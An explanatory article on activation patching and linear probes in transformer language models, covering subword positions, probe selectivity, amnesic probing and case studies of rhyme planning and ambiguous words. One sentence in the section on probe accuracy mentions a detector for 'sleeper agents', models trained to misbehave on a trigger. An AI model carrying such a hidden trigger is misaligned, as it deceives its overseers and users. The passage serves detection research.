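# Activation patching at a word's subword tokens as a test of whether a language model uses what a probe reads

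## Tokens, the residual stream, probes and patches

Activation patching is a way to find out which of a neural network's internal values affect its output. Researchers use it mostly on transformers, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The experimenter runs a model on one text, copies an internal value from that run into a run on a different text, and checks whether the second run's output moves towards the first's.

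Researchers often use activation patching to check a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a text, such as the country a landmark is in, from the model's internal values. A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses, so researchers patch to test whether the model uses it. The test is harder to apply when the property belongs to a word, because models often process a word in several pieces and the experimenter has to choose which piece to patch.

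### Tokens and positions

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, the units in the model's fixed vocabulary. Tokens used to approximate words. *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of tokenization, describes how that changed once neural models arrived. A modern tokenizer typically splits text into word-like units first, then splits some of those into smaller pieces called subwords.

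*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". The tokenizer of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, splits "Needle" into two subwords, so the six words become seven tokens: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in", "downtown". A token's position is its place in the sequence, so "Need" is at position 3 and "le" is at position 4.

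A word's meaning doesn't dictate how it is split into tokens. "Table" is a single token in many vocabularies, but an experimenter can feed the model "ta" followed by "ble" instead. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) uses this freedom to compare the whole and split versions of a word.

### The residual stream and causal attention

The model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers. Llama 2-7B, a common subject of newer experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each position keeps its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, then

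$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ comes from the layer's attention component and $m$ from its MLP, a small feed-forward network. The vector $h_i^{(l)}$ is the *state* at that position and layer. It is the thing that probes read and patches replace. For the Needle sentence GPT-2 XL computes 48 × 7 = 336 of them, leaving aside the starting vectors.

Because layers only add, a state is a sum of everything that earlier layers have written at its position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this out by unrolling the recursion. In the notation above, and ignoring some rescaling steps, it gives

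$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(a_i^{(k)} + m_i^{(k)}\right)$$

The MLP works on one position at a time. Attention is the only route by which information gets from one position to another. An attention component contains several heads, and each head takes a weighted sum over positions, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, express in roughly this form:

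$$\text{head}_i^{(l)} = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, W h_j^{(l-1)}$$

Here $W$ is a learned matrix, and the weights $\alpha_{i,j}$, which add up to 1, depend on the text. For split words, the condition $j \le i$ matters most. It restricts each position to reading from itself and earlier positions, which is called causal attention. The state at "Need" is therefore the same, at every layer, in any text that opens with "The Space Need". The first position whose state can reflect the whole word "Needle" is "le", the last subword. Experiments are needed to find out whether that state does reflect the whole word, and from which layer on.

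The model predicts the next token from the last layer's output at the last position, here "downtown". Information about the Space Needle has to reach that position through attention. *Causal Tracing (ROME)* (Arora, 2023), a reproduction of the example, measured a probability of 0.976 for "Seattle", so the information evidently does reach it. The next most likely token, at 0.003, was "Bellev", which is only the beginning of a word.

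### What a linear probe measures

To train a probe, a researcher collects states from many texts, always at the same layer and at a comparable position, and attaches a label to each. The states might come from the last subwords of landmark names, with label 1 for landmarks in the United States and 0 for the rest. A linear probe predicts the label from a weighted sum of the numbers in the state:

$$p(z = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

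The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training the probe adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ but not the language model. For a numeric property, such as a year or a size, the researcher drops $\sigma$ and uses $w \cdot h + b$ as the prediction.

The probe answers "1" when $w \cdot h + b$ is above zero. Its accuracy is the share of correct answers on states that it did not see in training:

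$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat z_n = z_n]$$

with $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If half the landmarks are American, guessing yields 50%. A score of 95% would mean that a flat boundary through the space of states puts nearly all American landmarks on one side and nearly all others on the other. The information is then *decodable* from the states at that layer and position.

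The vector $w$ defines a direction in the space of states, the *probed direction*, and the probe's score depends only on a state's component along it. Two states that differ only at right angles to $w$ therefore get the same score. An experimenter can patch the probed direction alone and leave the rest of the state in place. The probe's accuracy depends on the states and the labels, not on the model's own output, which is why Ferrando and colleagues treat a highly accurate probe as evidence of correlation only.

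### A patch, step by step

Patching needs two inputs. Call the run that supplies a state the *source run* and the run that receives it the *target run*. The experimenter picks a layer $l$ and a position $i$, and then:

1. runs the model on the source input, stores the state $h_i^{(l)}$ and notes the output;
2. runs the model on the target input without interfering, to learn its normal output;
3. runs the target input again, and at layer $l$ and position $i$ overwrites the state with the stored one;
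4. lets all later computation proceed, and reads the output.

As a formula, with $x_s$ and $x_t$ for the source and target inputs and $f$ for the model,

$$y_{\text{patched}} = f\left(x_t \mid \mathrm{do}\left(h_i^{(l)} := h_i^{(l)}(x_s)\right)\right)$$

The $\mathrm{do}$ notation, from causal inference, means that the experimenter sets a quantity to a chosen value, overriding whatever the computation would have given it.

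In step 4, the layers above $l$ at position $i$ build on the copied state, and attention at later positions reads it from layer $l+1$ onwards. Earlier positions don't change, because attention is causal. The patch also doesn't undo what later positions have already read from the target's own states at position $i$ in the layers up to $l$. If attention has moved the relevant information from "le" to "downtown" by layer 30, a patch on "le" at layer 40 comes too late. Overwriting "le" after the last layer cannot change the prediction, while overwriting "downtown" after the last layer reproduces the source's prediction exactly, regardless of how the model processes the word.

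Meng and colleagues used the Needle sentence for both runs. They left the source run unaltered, and in the target run they added random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". In Arora's reproduction, the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.976 to 0.026, below those of "Los" and "San". He then copied states from the source run into the noised run one at a time, trying every layer at each of the seven positions. If copying a state makes "Seattle" likely again, that state carries something that the later computation can turn into the right answer.

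The target can also be another ordinary sentence. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, pair "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in" and look for patches that change the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". Patching at the same position then assumes that the two sentences line up token for token. Northeastern's *Week 5*, a university course page on the method, therefore advises against swapping "France" for "The United States of America".

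A patch can work as predicted without producing the source's answer. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain internal location holds the sum of the first two. The target input is (1, 2, 3), with output 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), with output 15. If the hypothesis is right, copying that location's value from source to target should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which is neither run's original output. A patched output of 12 is rather strong evidence for the hypothesis, because few other accounts of the network would predict it.

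### Two basic measures

The *normalised effect* expresses how far a patch moves the output from the target's value towards the source's:

$$E = \frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{target}}}{y_{\text{source}} - y_{\text{target}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it produced the full difference between the runs. If a patch on "le" raised the probability of "Seattle" from 0.026 to 0.50, the effect would be 0.474 / 0.950, or about 0.50. In the adding network, the predicted output of 12 gives 6/9, or 0.67, even though the hypothesis is correct. The score is below 1 because the two inputs also differ in their third number, which the patched location does not hold. With (4, 5, 3) as the source, the same patch scores 1.

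The quantity $y$ can be any single number read from the output. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, and the difference here would be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Barez and colleagues call the same ratio "CFRecovery" and warn that it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 and is unreliable when the two runs have nearly equal outputs. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same scale under another name, reporting "recovery" from 0% to 100%.

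Older papers often give the numerator and denominator of $E$ separately, as the "indirect effect" and the "total effect". Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The state at the subject's last token at layer 15 had an average indirect effect of 8.7 points, so it accounts for about 0.47 of the total effect.

The *flip rate* counts answers. Over $N$ pairs in which the source and the target have different answers, it is the share for which the patched run gives the source's answer:

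$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{answer}_{\text{patched},n} = \text{answer}_{\text{source},n}\right]$$

A patch can have a positive normalised effect without causing a flip. For example, if the logit difference is +4 in the source run and −4 in the target run, a patch that brings it to −1 has a normalised effect of 0.375, but the difference is still negative. The flip rate is similar to "interchange intervention accuracy", which *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines over pairs of inputs. This measure counts the pairs for which the patched output matches the prediction of a hypothesised algorithm. For the adding network that prediction is 12, so a patched output of 12 would count as a success under interchange intervention accuracy but not as a flip.

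### History and other names

The method took shape between 2020 and 2022, in several lines of work that used different vocabularies.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2 using a method from medical statistics that separates a drug's direct effect on a patient from its effect through a side effect. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" was 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. The researchers then kept "nurse" in the prompt and set individual neurons at that word to the values they take for "man". They used only professions that the tokenizer leaves whole, so they didn't have to choose which subword to patch.

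In the same year, Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced the "interchange intervention" in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020). Their model was BERT, whose attention runs in both directions, and the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained probes at 36 locations and could decode the relation between two swapped words at nearly all of them. At the location they chose for the full patching experiment, they ran about 7 million patches, one for every pair of examples. The outputs changed as the hypothesised algorithm predicts within several subsets of the data, the largest with 98 examples. This partially supports the hypothesis, but the patching results are far less uniform than the probe results. The 2021 paper with the adding network developed a formal theory of the procedure. Meng and colleagues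 called their noise-based version "causal tracing" in 2022.

All these names, along with "resample ablation" and "resample intervention", refer to the same basic operation, but they tend to be used for different setups. "Causal tracing" usually implies a target run with added noise. "Interchange intervention" implies two ordinary inputs and an explicit algorithm to compare the model against. "Resample ablation" tends to mean copying a state from an altered input into the normal run to see what the model can no longer do.

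The labels for the two runs are even more confusing. Geiger's line of work uses "source" for the input that supplies the activations and "base" for the one that receives them, as does *Parasite Features* (2026). *CAuSE* (2025) swaps the two words for the same operation. "Clean" usually means the run with the correct answer, which can either supply or receive the activations. Ferrando and colleagues distinguish "noising", which damages a normal run, from "denoising", which repairs a damaged one, and they keep the labels "source" and "target" on the same inputs when the direction of copying reverses.

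| Work | Supplies the state | Receives the state |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | clean | corrupted |
| Zhang and Nanda | clean | corrupted |
| Barez and colleagues | usually corrupted | the ordinary input |
| *Parasite Features* | source | base |
| *CAuSE* | base | source |
| Ferrando and colleagues, noising | source | target, or clean |
| Ferrando and colleagues, denoising | target, or clean | source, or corrupted |

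The target run is the one that continues computing after the copy, whatever it is called in a given paper.

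## Information a probe can read and information the model uses

Suppose that the probe for American landmarks is right 95% of the time. It is tempting to conclude that the model uses a landmark's country when it continues the sentence. The conclusion needs four premises:

1. The probe scores well above chance on states that it did not see in training.
2. It does so because the state represents the landmark's country, and not because the probe worked out the country from something else.
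3. Later layers read the country from this state.
4. What they read affects the output.

Probe accuracy establishes only premise 1. Premise 2 fails if the probe has itself learned the task. For example, if a state holds only the landmark's identity, a flexible probe could still succeed by memorising which landmarks are American, and that information would then be in the probe rather than the model.

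Premise 3 can fail even when the information is in the state. An attention head that copies a subject's grammatical number to the verb might also copy the subject's country as a by-product, which nothing later uses. Barez and colleagues also warn of "leftover" information from earlier processing. Because layers only add to the residual stream, information that layer 3 wrote for use in layer 5 can still be readable at layer 30.

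*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) gives an arithmetic example from Ouro, a language model that runs its layers several times in loops. A probe can read an intermediate sum, a + b, at one position. At the end of the third loop, patching the part of that position's state that holds the answer changed the predicted digit to the source's in 90% of pairs, so a patch there can steer the output. Patching the part that holds a + b did so in 1.7%. The experiment patched only this position, so Ouro may still read the sum at another one.

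Premise 1 is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a linear detector for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The detector separates triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly. It only has to flag triggered inputs, so it doesn't matter whether the model uses the signal the detector reads.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe has learned the task itself. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model of an older, non-transformer type, for parts of speech, using a set of 45 tags. For the control task they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it for every occurrence, so that "the" might count as a plural noun throughout. ELMo cannot have learned these tags. A probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its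 tag. The *selectivity* of a probe is the difference between its two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real labels}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random labels}}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored about the same on the real tags (97.3%) but 92.8% on the random ones. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the random-tag score to 80.6% and barely changed the real-tag score, which was 97.2%. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

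Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe used it as a shortcut.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the method's assumption that success on random labels reflects the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The layer comparison above supports the objection, because the same linear probe memorises less well from ELMo's second layer. The random-label score therefore depends on the state as well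 as on the probe.

Random labels also have to let the probe use any shortcut it might take with the real labels. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a state from a model's written-out reasoning will produce a successful patch. Patches with states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting how far along a state is. One control therefore gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed the shuffled-label control.

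A selective probe supports premise 2 but has no bearing on premises 3 and 4.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing the information and checking whether the model got worse. To remove what a linear probe with weights $w$ reads, one subtracts the state's component along $w$:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

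Subtracting a probe's directions once is rarely enough, because other directions may carry the same information. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on the altered states, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then used BERT to predict words from the resulting states.

Removing any set of directions does damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives their results for BERT's final layer, where each state has 768 numbers. With nothing removed, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. This is high because the words were visible in the input.

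| Property | Most common label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
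| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

According to this test, the prediction depends on parts of speech but not on phrase boundaries, even though a probe reads phrase boundaries far better than chance. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and how much removing a property harms the prediction across the six properties. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because removing 738 of 768 directions at random does nearly as much damage.

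The finding about phrase boundaries applies to the final layer and to visible words. When the researchers hid the words, so that BERT had to infer them from context, removing phrase boundaries lowered its score by about one point. In this setting, removing them from the middle layers did the most harm. BERT may well use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and carry them to the final layer without using them there.

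A further check gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained the output layer. Performance recovered for most properties but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing those had also removed other information. Removal can also be incomplete, because the method removes only what a linear probe can read, and a later layer can sometimes rebuild a property removed from an earlier one.

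In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed a single probed direction and found that a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. If a state holds the same value in two places, deleting one copy leaves the other, and the effect on the model depends on which copy it reads. Repeated removal reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while removing random directions reduced it by under 3%. Some of the same representations had looked unimportant when Jiang removed only one direction.

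*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained models on strings of balanced brackets. Probes could read nesting depth from the models' states, but removing the directions the probes found barely changed the models' behaviour. Before concluding that the models ignore depth, one would want to know whether a newly trained probe could still read it after the removal.

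Barez and colleagues note that even if completely removing the information had no effect, this would not prove that the model doesn't use it, because the model may have another route to the same answer. Activation patching instead replaces the property's value with a wrong one and tests whether the output changes to match.

### Rhyming couplets: what the probes read

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) ran both kinds of test on the same models to find out whether a language model chooses a rhyme before it writes the line that ends in it. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, and that it represents candidate rhyme words at the line break before the second line (recounted in Jacopin, 2026, *Planning or Improvisation?*).

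A typical prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and gives the first line, "She felt a sudden sense of fright,". The model might continue "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The two obvious places where the model could hold the rhyme before the second line begins are the state at "fright" and the state at the line break. "Fright" is a single token in all 14 models tested, so this example involved no choice among subword tokens. The models came from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families and ranged from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters.

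For the probes, Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets. They then removed the second lines and had each model they were studying write its own. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of these couplets to predict the rhyme word that the model later produced, on average eight tokens after the line break, and tested them on the other 200. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the rhyme word clearly better than probes at the first few tokens of the new line. In Gemma-3, the largest gap between probes at the line break and at the first new token grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, the gap was not distinguishable from zero.

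Ma and Rui also trained probes to predict the token eight positions ahead in ordinary text, and these did no better than guessing from word frequencies. A rhyme word can therefore be read much further in advance than words usually can. But the probe may simply be inferring the rhyme word from the end of the first line. Attention can copy "fright" to the line break, and a probe trained on enough couplets can learn that "fright" goes with "night". Ordinary text has no such cue. The probe for Gemma-3-27B has about 1.4 billion weights, one for every combination of 262,208 tokens and 5,376 numbers in the state, which is enough to learn many such associations. A control task that paired each first-line ending with an arbitrary word would have helped to measure how much the probe learns by itself. Ma and Rui raise the possibility that the line break merely accumulates information through attention,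 and they use patching to find out.

### Rhyming couplets: what the patches changed

The patching experiment used five pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word: doom/dread, bliss/joy, dark/night, grief/pain and fright/fear. The words in each pair are close in meaning but have different rhymes. For the last pair, the target prompt began with "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the source prompt began with the same line ending in "fear". Both prompts then opened the second line with "and hoped that". When the state at "fright" was replaced with the state at "fear", one model completed the second line with "someone would appear."

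For each layer and position, Ma and Rui sampled 20 continuations per pair, 100 in total, and counted how many rhymed with the source's word. They also patched all layers at a position at once, which gave these rates:

| Model | Rhyme word patched (%) | Line break patched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63 | 7 |
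| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama-3 3B | 87 | 0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Patching the rhyme word redirected a large share of the rhymes in every model with at least about 3 or 4 billion parameters, and in some smaller ones. Patching the line break did so only in Gemma-3-27B. It redirected 7% of the rhymes in some other models, but this is probably coincidence, since even patching the rhyme word had little effect in one of them, Qwen3 0.6B.

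Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are the clearest cases of readable information without a detectable use. Probes at their line breaks are accurate, but replacing the whole state there doesn't change the rhyme. These models seem to attend back to the rhyme word when they generate the rhyme. The line break could still play a minor role, because the target's own rhyme word remains in the context during the patch and may outweigh the patched state.

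Patching one layer at a time showed where the information moves in Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers. In early layers, patching at the rhyme word was highly effective and patching at the line break was not. Around layer 30, the line-break patch became the more effective of the two. Its effect peaked at layer 33, where 63% of continuations used the source's rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%).

We would expect this pattern if attention copies the rhyme from the word to the line break at around layer 30. After that layer, the rhyme has already been copied, so a patch at the word comes too late to change it at the line break. If the line break is patched well before layer 30, attention still brings in the target's rhyme from the unpatched word afterward.

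### The five attention heads

To find the heads that do the copying, Ma and Rui first patched single heads at the line break, but this had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the line break to the rhyme word. Three heads put at least 95% of their attention there. Patching the top three together had almost no effect, but patching the top five produced the source's rhyme in 46% of continuations.

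A stricter version, called path patching, isolates one route through the model. Ma and Rui first ran the target input with only the rhyme word's state replaced, and stored the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then ran the original target input again and inserted only those stored outputs. The source's rhyme appeared in 57% of continuations, which is 90% of the rate from replacing the whole state at the best layer. The five heads are in layers 28 and 30, which fits the timing of the crossover. Patching the MLPs at the line break instead of the heads had no effect.

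Changing only the output of these attention heads at Gemma's line break is enough to change the rhyme several words later. Attention does put the rhyme information there, as the by-product account assumes, but this result makes it hard to argue that the model doesn't use it.

### Controls

A patch might change a rhyme simply by disrupting the model. To test this, Ma and Rui replaced the state at the rhyme word in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B with either a vector of zeros or a state from the same position in an unrelated sentence about sunny weather and singing birds. Both replacements produced the source's rhyme at rates near zero, with upper bounds of at most 17% at any layer. With the real patch on the fright/fear pair, the rate peaked at 90% in Qwen and 96% in Gemma.

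They did not run these two controls at the line break, where the result is more surprising. General disruption is still an unlikely explanation, because the measure counts only rhymes with the source's word, and these appeared 63% of the time. The neighbouring comma serves as a control for the line break, but only in Gemma, because Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge the two into one token. The comma comes after the rhyme word, so attention could have copied the rhyme there too, but patching it had almost no effect at any layer. Sets of heads chosen at random, or chosen for attending to the comma, also had no effect.

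### Five pairs, and evidence from other studies

The main weakness is the small number of pairs. The 20 samples from each pair share the same two words and the same sentence, so the 100 continuations amount to only five independent cases. Ma and Rui therefore computed the interval for the 63% by resampling pairs. At layer 33, the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Intervals based on so few cases tend to be too narrow, and picking the best of 62 layers raises the estimate slightly. The evidence that there is an effect in Gemma-3-27B is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

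A second method, steering, gave the same result with more data. Ma and Rui computed the average difference between states from lines with two different rhymes, using 100 prompts for each of ten rhymes, and added it to the state during generation. Steering at Gemma's line break between layers 30 and 40 produced the intended rhyme 85% to 95% of the time. Steering at the line breaks of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B had no detectable effect.

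In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) had already used steering on 23 models and 20 pairs of rhymes, and found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2, so their result is unique only among the models they patched. Size alone can't explain the effect, since Gemma 2 9B shows it and Llama-3.1-70B does not.

Other work also supports the negative results. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that Qwen3 models often complete couplets with a correct rhyme but do little planning. Jacopin patched Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break at every layer, using pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line. The source poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with the patch and 4 of 1,260 without it, which is not a significant difference. The patch did change the model's activations,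 since the line-break states in the two poems differed.

Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma-3-27B normally reads the rhyme from the line break, or does so only when an experimenter inserts a different rhyme there. Maar and colleagues provide some evidence by blocking attention to the rhyme word, the line break, or both while the model completed couplets. The model could still rhyme well with either one blocked, but not with both, and its lines led up to the rhyme best when neither was blocked. The line break therefore appears to contribute in normal operation, although the model can rhyme well without it.

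## Matching the source and the target

A patch changes the target run only to the extent that the copied state differs from the state it replaces, so it can test only the effects of differences between the two runs. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the method for non-experts, describes patching as a test of whether a state carries the information that distinguishes two behaviours. For example, the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are in different cities, but they also differ in age and in the spelling of their names. A successful patch from one to the other doesn't show which of these differences the later layers use.

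Patching has no effect where the source and target runs have identical states. Because attention is causal, two texts that open with the same words have the same states at every layer throughout that opening. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) ran into this problem in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, which studies whether models expect a living or a lifeless thing next. An existing dataset pairs "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" with "Amanda was respected by some picture". To see which noun a model prefers, the experimenter has to stop before the noun, which leaves two identical texts. Punzo et al. therefore built new pairs that differ in the verb, such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the".

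### Two designs in one pair of sentences

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) patches activations at words with two meanings, such as "bank". One of its sentence pairs begins "The steep bank holds" and "The local bank holds". Let the "steep" sentence be the source and the "local" sentence the target, and let $y$ be the logit of "water" minus the logit of "money" after "holds". Assume each word is one token and $y$ differs between the two runs.

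Write $\Delta$ for a value in the source run minus the same value in the target run. Since a state is the sum of its starting vector and everything that later layers have added,

$$\Delta h_i^{(l)} = \Delta h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(\Delta a_i^{(k)} + \Delta m_i^{(k)}\right)$$

The starting vector $h_i^{(0)}$ depends only on the token and, in some models, on its position.

The source and target prompts first differ at position 2, where the words themselves differ. Suppose the experimenter replaces the starting vector of "local" with that of "steep". The target run then has the same four starting vectors as the source run. These determine the rest of the computation, so $y_{\text{patched}} = y_{\text{source}}$ and the normalised effect is exactly 1, as it would be in a network with random weights. Success this early in the network is therefore trivial in this *different-word design*,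 because the patch is equivalent to typing the other word. In later layers the result is no longer guaranteed, but the copied state may still contain the word's identity along with any property that a probe reads from it.

The word at position 3 is "bank" in both runs, and only the earlier context differs. The starting vectors are equal, so $\Delta h_3^{(0)} = 0$ and a patch before the first layer has no effect. From layer 1 onwards, attention can bring information about "steep" or "local" to "bank", and the sum in the formula is no longer zero. Any effect of a patch in this *same-word design* must come from what the model has added at "bank".

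The normalised effects at the two ends of the network follow from the design alone:

| Position | Source token | Target token | Effect before the first layer | Effect after the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | The | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | steep | local | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | bank | bank | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | holds | holds | 0 | 1 |

At "bank" both ends are 0, so any effect in between is a finding about the model.

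A probe may read from the state at "bank" whether the word means a riverside or a financial institution. The same-word design suits this property because it depends on context. A property that a word has by itself, such as the country of a landmark, usually requires two different words, but if they share their last subword, a same-word patch is possible on that subword.

The derivation also changes how to read one set of results from Ma and Rui. Their first lines differ only in the last word, so replacing that word's state at every layer makes the target run nearly identical to the source run. The success rates of that patch therefore measure how often each model succeeds in rhyming with a given word. Three of the successes they print come from layers 0 to 2, where the patch is nearly the same as changing the word in the prompt. The line break is the same token in both runs, so a patch there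 can redirect rhymes, as it did in Gemma-3-27B, only if the model has added rhyme information at that position.

### The same word in two contexts

Scott and colleagues got the results that the same-word design predicts. After each patch, they measured what share of the ten most likely next tokens matched the source's. In GPT-2 Small, the share was 0.34 for patches in early layers, about 0.78 in middle layers and about 0.97 in late ones. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B showed the same rise. The early patches probably had no effect, because the researchers had selected pairs whose top ten tokens overlapped by less than 0.4 without any patch.

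The near-complete success in the last layer is less informative than the results in the middle layers. A patch after the last layer can change only the prediction made at the patched position, so near-complete success there implies that Scott and colleagues read the prediction directly after the ambiguous word. In that case, success in the last layer is guaranteed. The middle-layer results suggest that by then the model has already gathered at the word most of what it needs from the context.

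The source and target sentences have to differ before the word. Scott and colleagues give "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" as an example of a well-matched pair, but both open with "I went to the bank", so a left-to-right model has the same state at "bank" in both, and a patch there would have no effect.

Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, used two states from a single source text. In its first sentence, Maria goes to "France or Spain for physics, or Germany or France for math". The second sentence repeats the countries without the school subjects. The target text repeats both sentences and adds "She will go to France". They copied the state at either "France" in the source's second sentence to the final "France" in the target, then compared the probabilities of "for physics" and "for math". Across a range of models,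 each patch raised the probability of the matching continuation.

The copied word is "France" both times, so its identity can't explain why one state favours physics and the other maths. General disruption can't explain it either, because it shouldn't favour a different subject each time. But in this example the first "France" also goes with the subject mentioned first, so a state that recorded only "first in the list" might have the same effect. Boguraev and colleagues also wrote items that swap the two halves of the opening sentence, and the results for those items alone would distinguish between these explanations.

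Contexts that give "bank" different meanings usually differ in other ways too. Attention may have copied the word "steep" itself into the activations at "bank", and later layers may use that instead of the meaning that the probe reads. One check is to copy the activations at "bank" from several riverside contexts, such as "muddy" and "grassy". If the later layers use the meaning, all these sources should raise "water" relative to "money" in the "local" sentence. Copying from one riverside context to another should barely change the preference between the two words.

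*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) uses both designs to study familiar words with temporary new meanings. One prompt states that in this game "small" means "big" and asks for a synonym of "small". The usual meaning makes the model more likely to answer "tiny". The matched prompt replaces both occurrences of "small" with a bland word, and the model then favours "big" over "tiny" more strongly. Wang copied states from the bland-word prompt into the "small" prompt in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

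The prompts differ only at the two occurrences of "small". Patching both before the first layer would recreate the source input and score exactly 1. At the layers Wang compared, patching both scored between 0.59 and 0.89. Adding a patch at "big", which is the same token in both prompts, raised the score to between 0.92 and 1.06.

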